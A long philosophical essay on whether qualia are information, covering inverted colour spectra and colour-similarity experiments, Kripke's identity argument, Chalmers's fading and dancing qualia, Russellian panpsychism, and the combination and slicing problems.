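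The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that consciousness is how information feels when something processes it in certain complex ways. He treats consciousness as a state of matter, like being liquid, and says that matter in this state must store a lot of information, process it, be fairly independent of its surroundings and be integrated, meaning that it does not divide into nearly separate parts. A hard disk stores information but does not process it by itself, and a camera chip is not integrated. These requirements rule out experience in most objects, though all four properties come in degrees and Tegmark does not say how much of each is enough.

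Tegmark also found that integration is surprisingly hard to achieve. By his calculation, one standard kind of model network with as many neurons as a human brain could integrate only about 37 bits of information. A glance out of a window seems to contain far more, which he presents as an unsolved puzzle. His formula also explains less than it seems to, because it already contains the word "feels". Read literally, it makes experience a feature of some information, which is closer to Chalmers's double-aspect principle than to the claim that a quale is information.

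### Another subject in the same head

This evidence shows that much of the information in a person's brain is not part of her experience. Chalmers replies, on behalf of the view that every piece of information is felt, that something else in her brain may feel it. If one of her neurons had some simple experience, we would not expect her to know about it, just as we would not if a tiny conscious creature had taken the neuron's place. The same goes for the larger systems that process information unconsciously. She is one information-processing system among many in her head, perhaps the one that makes information available for controlling her behaviour as a whole and for telling other people about it, so she has no more access to the other systems' experiences than to her neighbours'.

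The idea is older than Chalmers. In 1898 the psychologist Boris Sidis found that people could guess the identity of things they said were too dim or distant to see, and he took this as evidence of "a secondary subwaking self" that saw them. Signal detection theorists later gave the simpler explanation that the people themselves had seen the things faintly. That explanation is harder to apply to the masked numbers or the cerebellum, so Chalmers's reply is more plausible in those cases.

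No experiment that relies on reports could rule out feeling in a brain system that cannot report it. Weiskrantz asked blindsight patients to press a key after every guess to indicate whether they had seen anything, a method that *A little history goes a long way* credits him with introducing. But the presses come from the system that controls the hand and takes part in the conversation. If another system in the same head felt something, the patient would still answer no. Some researchers try to avoid reports by tracking eye movements or recording brain activity. Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, point out that such studies still need a criterion for sorting trials into conscious and unconscious, and that using reports for this risks confusing what people feel with what they can report.

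There can still be indirect evidence for a second subject. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. If a picture of a spoon then appears where only the right half can see it, the patient may say that he saw nothing, while his left hand picks a spoon out of a box. The right half can recognise objects, follow simple instructions and choose between things. Abilities like these lead people to think that dogs and monkeys have experience, so many researchers have concluded that such a patient has two streams of consciousness, though others disagree. The cerebellum has no comparable abilities, and neither does whatever part of the brain processes a masked number. This is a reason to doubt that they contain a subject with a rich experience, but it doesn't count against the bare flashes that Chalmers considered for thermostats,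 which would have no effects that anyone could look for.

The reply therefore saves the view that all information is felt, but it also removes a possible source of support for it. People know that some information goes with experience because they have the experience, but they can know this directly only about information that they themselves feel. They cannot conclude from it whether other information is felt. The argument that it is felt has to come from somewhere else, such as Chalmers's claim that a law without exceptions would be simpler.

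IIT needs a version of the same reply. Its exclusion rule prevents overlapping systems from each having an experience, but the small modules of the cerebellum need not overlap with the cortical system that has the person's experience, in which case they would have tiny experiences of their own. Nobody can check this by calculation, because phi is undefined for a real brain.

A number shown for 43 milliseconds is visible on its own. With letters around it, people don't see it, although it sends much the same first signals into the visual cortex. An identity theorist who doesn't want hidden subjects therefore has to say that the quale includes what happens after those signals, whether that is a broadcast, an effect on the person's beliefs or integration with the rest of the cortex. But if information is felt because of its role in the rest of the brain, two people could have the same information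 about turquoise in their visual cortex although only one of them saw turquoise.

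## Exchanged colours: whether information fixes how experience feels

Suppose two people have the same information about turquoise throughout their brains, not only in the visual cortex. If a quale is information, turquoise must look the same to both. Many philosophers think it might not. They can imagine that one sees turquoise the way the other sees orange, although both point to the same paint samples and use the same words for them.

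### What similarity captures

Information captures a good deal about colour experience, since every difference between colours that someone can see and report has a counterpart in her brain's processing. Chalmers calls this match between the structure of experience and the structure of the information available for report and control "structural coherence". Positions in the visual field likewise correspond to positions in visual processing, and a stronger emotion has a greater effect on what the person does next. Someone who knew only how an animal's visual system sorted light could therefore infer that its colours formed a three-dimensional space, and which colours resembled each other, without knowing what any of them was like.

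Researchers who compare people's colour spaces usually assume that one person's experience of a red card corresponds to another's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, dropped this assumption and had a computer match the colours from similarities alone. Suppose, for example, that one group of people rates the differences among three shades as 1, 3 and 4, and another group gives the same ratings for three unlabelled shades. Because the three differences are all different, only one way of pairing the shades fits. But if the differences were 2, 2 and 4, swapping the two shades that are 4 apart would fit the ratings just as well.

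The real experiment used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs. Volunteers, 426 with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind, rated how different the colours in a pair looked. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of groups of 128 people and repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives averages over these repeats, except that each correlation comes from a single pair of groups.

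| Groups compared | Colour matched with itself | Itself among the five likeliest matches | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

Overall, colour-blind people's ratings agree fairly well with everyone else's, but reds and greens lie close together in colour-blind people's colour space, and that was probably enough to make the matching fail.

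These results make a straight exchange of red and green unlikely. If someone saw red wherever others saw green, and vice versa, her ratings would match theirs only if the colour space looked the same after the exchange, like the shades that were 2, 2 and 4 apart. The computer would then have matched red with green as readily as red with red. Instead, it matched red with red quite reliably, which suggests that human colour space is lopsided and that a straight exchange would show up in the ratings. A few unusual people could still have gone unnoticed in groups of 128, though. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

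Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a simpler version for children, with nine colours and a four-point scale. Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults gave very similar ratings, although children's use of colour names changes a lot over those years. The researchers also reported slight changes with age. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reproduced these changes by adding random errors to adults' answers, with more errors for younger ages. Errors can have this effect because, when adults put a pair of colours at one end of the scale, mistakes can only move the average towards the middle.

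Bosten and Franklin also object to calling such results a measurement of qualia. Models of the early signals in the eye and visual pathways predict most similarity ratings, so two people with similar eyes will give similar ratings whatever red is like for each of them. Brain recordings have the same limitation. Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert recorded brain activity while 15 people looked at reds, greens and yellows, and could tell from the activity alone which colour a person was seeing. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, the responses were much alike from brain to brain, but Bartels said the results cannot show how it feels to see red.

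### What similarity leaves out

An exchange could also give someone colours that are all foreign to the rest of us, yet related to one another exactly as ours are. The philosopher Keith Allen similarly argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that two people could have experiences with the same structure although every colour looked different to them. Similarity ratings would not detect this difference. Kawakita and colleagues accept that a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. They also don't conclude that language models see colours, although the models produce colour similarities that match people's.

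A strict structuralist denies that colours have any character beyond their relations to one another. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) describes an approach on which the redness of red just is its place among the other colours, such as being more like orange than like blue. If so, a foreign set of colours with the same relations would be our colours. This would suit someone who identifies qualia with positions in an information space. But colours seem to be similar because of what each is like, just as two people are similar in height because of how tall each is. If a woman sees nothing but turquoise for a minute, her experience seems to have a definite character that doesn't depend on how turquoise compares with other colours.

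Defenders of IIT think they can keep structure and avoid this difficulty. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, hold that "all quality is structure", but they mean the structure within a single experience, which IIT equates with a structure of causes and effects. They agree that matching similarities between experiences are necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. But people can find parts and relations in the look of a wall and not in the look of turquoise, and Hendren and colleagues concede that colours are notoriously difficult to break down by introspection. They hope similarity ratings will provide clues to the hidden structure, but its existence is still a conjecture.

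In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, the newest account of this kind, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) trace the difference between seeing and hearing to symmetries in how the brain encodes its inputs. Hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, whereas pitches keep rising. This plausibly explains why the two senses have different structures. But if hue were only a position on a perfect circle, everyone's hues could be rotated by a quarter-turn without changing how they are related. Oizumi and colleagues treat exact symmetry as an idealisation that real brains only approach, and they leave open whether qualia are intrinsic or relational.

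### Exchanged colours and Mary

In the traditional example, which goes back to John Locke, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another. Skokowski uses a human and a silicon-based Martian who respond to a daisy in exactly the same way and pick the same chip from a book of colours, although one of them sees what the other would call green. If this could happen, the two would share all their information processing but not their qualia, so qualia could not be information processing. The example also counts against other versions of the identity claim. On Dretske's account, both have states whose function is to indicate the daisy's colour, so their qualia should not differ. IIT can allow a difference, because a human and a Martian who behave alike may have different causal structures. But it is just as easy to imagine exchanged colours in two people with the same causal structure.

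The case of Mary, the scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room, raises the same problem, as the American philosopher David Lewis showed in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). For Lewis, to gain information is to rule out possibilities, as someone does who learns that a coin came up heads. Mary's lessons have ruled out every physical possibility but one. According to what Lewis calls the hypothesis of phenomenal information, this still leaves open several possibilities about how roses look to people, and she can rule out all but one of them only by seeing a rose. These possibilities are exchanged spectra, worlds that are physically alike but in which roses look different. Anyone who thinks Mary gains this kind of information therefore accepts that colours could be exchanged.

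Lewis rejected the hypothesis. He pointed out that a course on souls and their nonphysical properties wouldn't teach Mary what red looks like any more than physics lessons would, so her ignorance is no sign that physics in particular has left something out. He also argued that phenomenal information would have no effects. If physics fully explains why Mary's lips move when she says "so that's what red is like", the supposed extra fact had no part in making her say it. In his view, Mary gains abilities rather than information. She can now remember, imagine and recognise red, much as someone who learns to whistle acquires a skill that no book could have given her.

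The comparison with skills is the weakest part of this. A customer looking at one of forty similar turquoises on a paint chart knows what that shade is like while she looks at it. An hour later she may be unable to imagine it or pick it out from its neighbours, so her knowledge was not an ability to do either. Lewis's point about lessons is stronger, because it suggests that the problem lies in learning about experience from descriptions of any sort. Le, in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, notes that a description of a fire doesn't burn, so it proves little that a description of a pain doesn't hurt. Le still thinks the cases differ, since one can state exactly how hot a fire is without conveying any sensation, whereas a description of a pain is meant to capture the feeling itself. But Le also allows that a brain's physical state might determine which quality a person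 experiences even if no description could convey it, which is all an identity theorist needs.

### Why an identity allows no exceptions

In lectures given in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke showed why the identity theorist can't simply reply that exchanged colours are imaginable but never occur. Smart had taken the identity of sensations with brain processes to be contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise, like the identity of lightning with an electrical discharge. Kripke argued that this confuses how people discover a fact with whether it could have been false. Astronomers had to discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, but both are Venus, and Venus could not have existed without itself. Some other planet might have shone in the evening sky, but it would not have been Venus.

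If the look of turquoise is a certain pattern of information, the pattern could not occur without that look, whatever the laws of nature were. A copy of the pattern that was unfelt, or that felt like orange, would be impossible. A law of nature, by contrast, need only hold in our universe. Physicists can hold that gravity never fails here and still allow that there could have been a universe without it.

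An identity theorist therefore has to explain why something impossible is so easy to imagine. In the case of water, people who think they can imagine water that isn't H₂O are really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. Kripke argued that this explanation fails for pain, because a state that felt exactly like pain would be pain. Likewise, someone who imagines the pattern of information without the look of turquoise can't be confusing the quale with something that merely looks like turquoise, because the quale is just that look.

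The usual reply, which many physicalists also give about Mary, is that people can have two concepts of a single fact. A student who knows Cicero from his speeches and Tully from a letter can imagine that Tully died first, although they were the same man. Similarly, a neuroscientist can think of a brain state in terms of its structure, or as "this look" while she is in it, and reasoning alone will not tell her that both concepts apply to the same state. On this reply, exchanged colours are easy to imagine for the same reason that Tully dying before Cicero is, but both are impossible.

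The comparison with Cicero has a flaw. The student learns something because she knew one name as that of the man who made the speeches and the other as that of the man who received the letter, which are different facts. If "this look" is tied to its brain state by how the state feels, then the feeling is a further fact, and the identity theorist has to say what it is. Defenders answer that the concept applies to the state directly, without relying on any other feature of it. This is possible, though there is no clear example outside the disputed case. Another difference, which Le points out, is that chemists identified water with H₂O by matching properties they could measure on both sides, whereas only one side of the supposed identity between a quale and a physical state can be measured.

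Chalmers thinks the two-concepts reply either misunderstands Kripke or needs a new kind of necessity that nobody has reason to believe in. He adds that even if the reply were right, nobody could derive the links between physical states and experiences from physics, so a theory would still have to take them as basic. That seems a fair description of the position. The reply protects the identity claim from the exchanged spectrum by giving a reason not to trust imagination here, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

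### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers agrees that exchanged colours are conceivable, but he thinks they never occur between systems organised in the same way. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) sets out his two-part argument in full. The first part is the gradual replacement that Bishop borrowed for his robot with deleted branches. A man at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms while engineers swap his neurons for equivalent silicon chips, one at a time, until none are left. His brain keeps the same functional organisation throughout, so he says and does exactly what he would have done with neurons.

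If the final robot feels nothing, the man's experience either disappeared all at once or faded. If it disappeared when a single neuron was replaced, an engineer could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching that neuron in and out. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with such a jump. If it faded, then halfway through the replacement there would be a person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble while exclaiming about the brilliant uniforms and the noise. Joe would be sensible and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.

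Searle described this stage as a nightmare in which the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that Joe couldn't be having these thoughts. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did, so no process in his head could be the horror or the wish to cry out.

The strangeness of fading qualia makes it likely that the robot has experience, but not that its experience is like the man's. If his red turned gradually into blue, the people at the stages in between would see as many different shades as he did, and they wouldn't be wrong about how vivid these were. To rule out such a change, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must make a noticeable difference.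 The engineers build the silicon circuit for that step, install it beside the neurons it copies, and fit a switch that lets either circuit drive the rest of the brain. When they flip the switch, the man's experience of an apple on his desk changes from red to blue, and when they flip it back, it changes to red again. He goes on with his work throughout, because his functional organisation hasn't changed. Chalmers considers this absurd and concludes that the silicon circuit must produce the same red.

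### Whether he would notice

Both parts depend on the premise that, for people who are rational and paying attention, "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change." Chalmers treats this as an empirical generalisation. It fits ordinary life, where people notice that a room has become dark or that a headache has gone.

But in all those cases the processing in the brain changed along with the experience. Chalmers himself says that when we fall asleep, experience fades along with a change in functioning. The operation is designed to change experience without changing functioning, so ordinary cases offer little guidance. They are also one-sided evidence, because nobody can report a change they didn't notice. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) supposes that the front of the brain does the introspecting, and that the switch alters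 something further back without altering the signals that reach the front. Schwitzgebel argues that it would not be at all absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience.

Memory makes this easier to accept. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the man has to compare it with his memory of the red he saw a moment ago. If the brain uses the same circuit for seeing a colour and for remembering it, after the switch he will remember the apple as blue. He would have no memory of red to compare it with, and failing to notice the change would be no more irrational than failing to notice that everything in the universe had doubled in size.

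Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection to the claim that Joe is in good mental order. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as the original man's because they have the same organisation. But if Joe's reports about his experience are all wrong, the processes that produce them are plainly malfunctioning, and defining a malfunction as a change in organisation begs the question. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, show that a conscious person can be massively wrong about experience. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired. Anyone who thinks the final robot feels nothing already distrusts its reports, and so needs a reason to trust Joe's, which are produced in the same way.

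In Mogensen's own reply, the experience never fades. Imagine that admirers replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, speck by speck. At some point it will be unclear whether there is still a bronze statue, but there will never be a bronze of anyone else. Perhaps the man's experience of bright uniforms is likewise a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace his neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, and so whether he has that experience, but he never has a pale pink one instead. For this to work even if the engineers replace all the visual neurons first, Mogensen has to assume that experience belongs to a brain-wide pattern as a whole. Otherwise, at some stage the man would be able to hear but not see, and would say that he could see.

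This is a consistent way out for someone who thinks only brains are conscious, but it requires borderline cases of experience, which Chalmers rejects and an identity theorist can accept. Mogensen finds borderline cases more credible than a sharp line where experience began, somewhere in the slow evolution from single cells to people.

Chalmers has a strong answer to the doubts about noticing. If experience can change without anyone being able to tell, ordinary qualia may be changing all the time. The molecules in a neuron are constantly changing while its function stays the same, and he sees no principled reason why silicon should alter experience when a change of molecules does not. His opponents can reply with a principle, such as that experience requires living cells. But they can no longer say that turquoise looks the same today as it did yesterday because they would have noticed a change.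 They have to rely on a theory about which physical changes affect experience. Even so, Mogensen notes that Chalmers, who first preferred the dancing qualia argument, has since come to regard fading qualia as the stronger of the two.

IIT's defenders have to reject the premise too. Chalmers extends the argument by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs until a single one does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. If experience survives every step, it survives in a system much like a computer simulating a brain, which according to IIT has hardly any experience. So a defender of IIT must accept that at some point the patient's experience dwindles or vanishes while he goes on describing it in detail. IIT already implies that a simulated Tononi would be wrong about his own experience, but the operation makes this problem more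 vivid.

### A law or an identity

Chalmers does not conclude from the replacement argument that a quale is a form of organisation, because the argument concerns only what experience is tied to in the physical world, not how strong the tie is. The argument starts from regularities that people observe in themselves, such as that they can usually tell when a colour changes, and these support a law of nature, as observations of falling bodies do. Chalmers grants that fading or dancing qualia arguably involve no contradiction. Given Kripke's point, a single possible case of the same organisation with a different quale would refute the identity, even if no such case ever occurs. Chalmers therefore calls his position "nonreductive functionalism", on which organisation fully determines experience in this world but experience is still something further.

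An identity theorist can accept the results of the thought experiments but explain them differently. The man's red stays the same because the organisation stays the same and the red is the organisation. This explanation needs no extra law, which was Smart's reason for preferring identities. No observation could favour Chalmers's view over this one, since both predict that the apple will go on looking red. The two views differ on whether being able to imagine exchanged colours is good evidence that they are possible, and the two-concepts reply gives some reason to doubt that it is.

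Either way, the replacement argument gives panpsychism only limited support. It supports attributing experience to whatever has the same organisation as a conscious being, and a thermostat doesn't have the same organisation as anything known to be conscious. To attribute experience to thermostats, Chalmers needs the more speculative double-aspect principle. If information fixes only how experiences are related, something else has to make red look the way it does, and some panpsychists look for it in whatever carries the information.

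## The electron: what carries the information, and how small experiences combine

Some panpsychists reach their conclusion without assuming that information is everywhere. They start from how little physicists can say about what matter is. Physicists explain an electron's charge by how strongly it repels other electrons and attracts protons at each distance, and its mass by how hard it is to speed up and how strongly it pulls on other things. This describes what charge and mass do, but not what the electron is like apart from its effects. Bertrand Russell drew attention to this gap in 1927. A panpsychist can fill it by supposing that an electron has, in itself, a very simple experience.

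### It from bit

Physicists learn about electrons from measuring devices, and in quantum physics a measurement comes down to yes-or-no answers. Wheeler (1989), in *Information, Physics, Quantum*, proposed that every particle, every field and even space and time ultimately get their existence from these answers, an idea he summed up as "it from bit".

When a light detector clicks, a physicist will say that a photon caused the click. Wheeler thinks that the recorded click is the basic fact, and that talk of a photon travelling to the detector claims more than was recorded. Similarly, he thinks an electron has no position until a device measures one. He treats magnetic fields the same way. When a physicist sends electrons through two slits, they land in a striped pattern. If she turns on a magnetic field in a region between the two paths, the stripes shift, and the size of the shift gives the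 magnetic flux between the paths. She learns about the field by counting the clicks at each detector.

Wheeler's bits depend on measuring devices and observers. He describes a loop in which physics gives rise to observers, observers give rise to information, and information gives rise to physics. A theory of qualia needs information that is independent of observers, so Wheeler's information does not meet that need. He also does not claim that electrons feel anything.

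Chalmers gives "it from bit" a different meaning, one that doesn't involve observers. In physical theory, a particular amount of charge is just a position in an information space. It differs from other amounts in its effects, and anything with the same pattern of effects could play the same role. If the universe were a giant computer with a memory register for each particle's charge, the people in it could never find out. One might therefore drop the registers, and everything else that could underlie the pattern, and say that the world consists only of differences and the causal relations among them. Chalmers calls this picture "strangely beautiful", but he doubts it is complete.

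### What the differences are differences in

A rook in chess is whatever moves as a rook does, so it can be a piece of carved ivory or a bottle top. But it has to be something, and even two masters who play without a board keep the position in their memories. Chalmers thinks it plausible that physical differences must likewise be differences in something. Russell objected similarly to a world of pure relations, in which "all the things in the world will merely be each others' washing". He was alluding to the joke about a village where everyone earns a living by doing the neighbours' laundry.

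Chalmers adds that two physical properties could form the same kind of information space, since mass and charge both vary along a scale, and that only something beyond information could then distinguish them. This argument is less convincing because mass and charge obey different laws, and a believer in pure information can answer that those laws are all that distinguishes them.

Experience is the other difficulty for a world of pure information, because the look of turquoise seems to be more than a position among the other colours. Chalmers suggests one solution to both difficulties, which he sums up as "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." Physical differences need something to carry them, and qualia are the only things we know of that seem to have a nature beyond their relations. So perhaps qualia, or something close to them, carry the differences.

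Chalmers's proposal reverses the identity claim, because qualia would underlie information without being a kind of it. If a quale is information, it is like a melody, which a violin or a flute can play. On his proposal, it is more like the sound of the violin playing the melody. The same information could then have a different carrier, and the experience would differ even though every physical measurement came out the same. The argument applies directly to the smallest things, so it doesn't need any particular kind of information to be widespread. It leaves open whether a thermostat or a rock has an experience of its own.

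### Why anyone would believe it

In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) combines two seemingly conflicting arguments into what he considers perhaps the best reason to believe panpsychism. The first is that people can imagine a copy of a person that is physically exact but feels nothing. If such a copy is possible, experience is something over and above the physical. The second is that a pain seems to make an arm move, but physicists expect every movement to have a complete physical cause, which would leave nothing for a nonphysical pain to cause.

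If experiences carry the physical differences, both arguments keep some of their force, but neither is fatal. The imagined copy is incomplete because it matches the person only in the relations that physicists describe and leaves out whatever stands in those relations. The pain can help move the arm because the physical cause of the movement is made of experience.

This would also partly answer David Lewis's complaint that a fact about what red is like could have no part in moving Mary's lips when she describes it. The qualia in her brain would help to move them. But her lips would move in the same way if a quite different quality carried the same physical differences, so her words still don't depend on what red in particular is like.

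### Experiences, precursors and colours that nobody sees

Philosophers who accept that physical differences have carriers disagree about whether the carriers are felt. According to Russellian panpsychism, at least some of them are. For panpsychism to be true, Chalmers requires only that all members of some basic physical type, such as all photons, have experience. He expects a particle's experience to be much simpler than seeing red, just as seeing red is much simpler than a stream of thought.

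A panprotopsychist holds that the carriers are only the unfelt raw material of experience. By itself, that would also describe an ordinary materialist, who thinks unfeeling particles make up a feeling brain. Chalmers therefore adds that the carriers' properties must be more than structural, and that someone who knew all about them and their arrangement could work out, by reasoning alone, what the resulting experience was like. Nobody can name a property that meets these conditions, so the view is so far little more than a description of what a solution would look like.

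In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016), the British philosopher Sam Coleman defends the idea that the carriers of information are qualities like those we experience, such as colours, except that nobody experiences them. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called this view panqualityism, and William James and Bertrand Russell held versions of it.

| View | What carries an electron's charge | Does the electron feel anything? | What its defenders have to explain |
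|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian panpsychism | A simple experience | Yes | How small subjects make up a large one |
| Panprotopsychism | A property that can help to make up experience | No | What that property is |
| Panqualityism | A quality that nobody experiences | No | How anyone becomes aware of qualities |
| Pure structure | Nothing | No reason to think so | How a felt quality can be pure structure |

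Most people think that a tomato stays red in a closed cupboard, but a pain that nobody feels is much harder to make sense of, and Coleman acknowledges that some people find the whole idea incoherent. Chalmers objects that even if a brain contained every quality in a visual field, one could still imagine that nobody was aware of them. He reports that Coleman explains awareness by its function. That makes the theory a compromise with functionalism, since redness would carry the information and seeing it would be a kind of processing. The theory would fit the evidence from masked numbers, because a brain could contain many qualities that the person was never aware of. But it would still face the functionalist's problem of explaining why that processing makes a quality felt.

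### Structure all the way down

Some philosophers deny that structure needs a carrier. They hold that relations are all there is, a position called ontic structural realism. SelfAwarePatterns' *Information, computation, and reality* (2022) distinguishes this from the view that relations are all we can know about the world, which leaves room for unknown carriers.

Defenders of the stronger position can point out that no experiment has required a carrier and that none could, since the carrier would have no effects beyond those already in the equations. They can also question the feeling that a world of pure relations is too insubstantial to be real. Wheeler remarks that a table became no less solid when physicists found that it was almost entirely empty space. Perhaps differences seem to need something that differs only because everyday objects, such as chess pieces, are made of something,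 but that doesn't show that electrons must be.

Chalmers thinks physics can respectably be viewed as pure structure with nothing carrying it. He looks further mainly because experience doesn't seem to be pure structure, whereas an identity theorist holds that it is. Someone who thinks turquoise is a position in an information space, or one of IIT's structures of causes and effects, can accept a world without carriers and doesn't need felt electrons. So the carrier argument doesn't refute the identity claim, but it does show that the identity theorist has to explain all of a colour's character by structure.

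Even if carriers exist, it is uncertain whether they are felt. The main reason to think so is economy, since qualia are the only properties beyond structure that anyone knows, and treating carriers as qualia avoids positing an unknown kind of property. But people know their own qualia by having them, and couldn't know any other sort of carrier in that way. Their knowing only qualia is therefore poor evidence about what other carriers are like. Russell himself finally concluded that the carriers were neither mental nor physical.

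### The combination problem

A woman looking out of a window has a single experience that includes trees, sky and traffic noise. If her electrons and quarks have experiences too, how do those combine into hers? In 1890 William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody thinks of the whole sentence. Coleman finds the same thought in the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that if atoms were alive, bringing them together would produce only a crowd of living atoms.

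Chalmers states the problem in the same form as the argument about the unfeeling copy. We can imagine all the particles in the woman's brain having their tiny experiences, arranged as they are now, while nobody sees the trees. If that is possible, the small experiences don't make up hers. This is awkward for panpsychists, most of whom rejected materialism because they could imagine the unfeeling copy. If they say that imagination is unreliable about particles, they need a reason to trust it about physical copies. Chalmers rightly says that materialists have a combination problem at least as hard, but panpsychists accept that electrons have experiences because they hope to do better than materialists.

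He thinks the problem feels insoluble partly because people picture a subject as something simple that can't have other subjects as parts. Introspection doesn't establish that people are subjects of this sort, and a panpsychist who wants small experiences to make up large ones almost certainly has to deny that they are. This removes an obstacle but doesn't explain how small experiences combine.

The qualities have to combine as well. Particles have only a few basic properties, so on the carrier view a few basic qualities must produce every colour, smell and ache. A printer makes thousands of colours from four inks, but no mixture of inks produces the sound of a trumpet. Coleman takes a related difficulty from Lucretius, who observed that a perfumer starts with an odourless oil because a scented one would taint the perfume. If every electron has a fixed quality, that quality should taint the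 look of the sky, the smell of roses and the pain of a pinch, since all of them involve electrons of the same kind. Coleman acknowledges that this is as much a problem for his unexperienced qualities as for tiny experiences.

One proposal for how subjects combine, which the British philosopher Philip Goff calls phenomenal bonding, is that some relation among particles binds their experiences into one. The relation might be that of being experienced together. Coleman replies that experiences can be had together only by some subject, just as people can be punched together only by someone, and that subject is what the relation was supposed to explain. The electrons in hydrogen and oxygen atoms explain why the atoms bond, but nothing about a subject explains why it would bond with another. Coleman concludes that the small subjects contribute nothing to the explanation, so we have no reason to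 believe in them. This is a strong objection, because the experiences of electrons were meant to explain the experiences of brains.

Chalmers suggested that small experiences might combine according to the information state that the particles jointly realize. The large experience would then get its structure from the information and its quality from the particles that carry it. This could explain why people have a smooth visual field, rather than the jagged one we would expect if small experiences added up like bricks in a wall. The proposal uses both ideas about qualia, but Chalmers doesn't claim to understand why experiences would combine in this way. He also considers a law of nature that simply adds a large experience whenever the information is right. That would work, but it would lose the simplicity that made the carrier view attractive.

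Another proposal is that small experiences fuse, so that the large one replaces them instead of existing alongside them. This avoids the question of how one subject could at the same time be many. It is harder to say what physical event the fusion would be. Two entangled particles have a joint state that descriptions of each particle alone don't capture, but nothing similar seems to unite the parts of a brain.

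Another option is to make the universe the basic subject, with people as parts of it. Coleman credits James with an argument against this. A woman can wonder what her friend is thinking. If the universe has both their experiences, it already knows what the friend is thinking, so it can't wonder about it, and her wondering can't be part of its experience.

### How many subjects

If information determines how experiences combine, a theory of combination can imply too many subjects, which again raises Chalmers's worry about near-duplicate experiences in one head. A hundred neurons form about 10³⁰ different groups, and many of the larger groups would have almost the same information as the whole hundred.

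Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson devised a case, the slicing problem, in which even the number of systems is unclear. They imagine a computer that runs on water, with a stream for 1 and no stream for 0. In one of its logic gates, two jets face each other across a chamber. If both are on, they collide and the water falls into a cup that leads to the output pipe. If only one is on, it shoots past the cup and down a drain. This is an AND gate, and swapping the drain and the output makes it an XOR gate. These two gates are enough to build any digital computer.

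The gates have the same shape from front to back, so a thin sheet can slide down the middle of every pipe and gate without stopping anything. Where two jets meet, their front halves still meet each other, and so do their back halves. There are now two complete computers doing the same computation, and dye added to one never reaches the other. Removing the sheet makes them one computer again.

Suppose that running this computation is enough for some experience. How many subjects are there when the sheet is in? If there are two, pressing a button has created a second subject without adding any water or any new step to the computation, and more sheets would create more subjects. If there is still only one, because there is only one computation, then a single drop out of place in one half would create a second subject by making the computations differ. One could say that the second subject appears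 gradually, but then we would have to explain what half of an extra subject is. Counting subjects by counting computations also has a disturbing moral consequence. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical would leave only one sufferer.

Cutting a rope lengthwise causes no such trouble, because whether a thick rope was already two thin ones depends on how we choose to count. Most people think the number of beings in pain does not depend on such a choice, and the slicing problem is a difficulty only for people who hold that view.

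The problem also affects IIT. One could build Tononi's grid of XOR gates out of water, with every gate sliceable. After slicing, each half would have the same causal structure as the original whole and so, according to IIT, the same experience. IIT's exclusion rule gives a definite count of subjects, but it forbids only overlapping ones, so it allows both halves. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson prefer theories that tie experience to a physical quantity, such as the energy in a field, because slicing would then leave two weaker subjects and no more experience in total. A panpsychist who thinks qualia carry information could say something similar, since each half contains half of the carriers. That reply needs an account of how the carriers' experiences combine, which nobody has.

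### When small experiences give way to a large one

IIT gives a rule for when small experiences combine, even if it doesn't explain how. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, points out that IIT's exclusion postulate makes it a theory of fusion. As long as the neurons in a group have more integrated information individually than together, each has its own small experience. Once the group has more, it has one experience and the neurons have none. An electron might likewise lose its experience when it joins a brain and regain it when it leaves.

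Whether a lone electron has any experience under IIT is uncertain. IIT's formulas require separate units, while physicists regard an electron as a disturbance in a continuous field. Mørch reports that in 2014 Adam Barrett proposed an extension of IIT to fields on which a lone electron has some phi, but she notes that other extensions might give a different answer.

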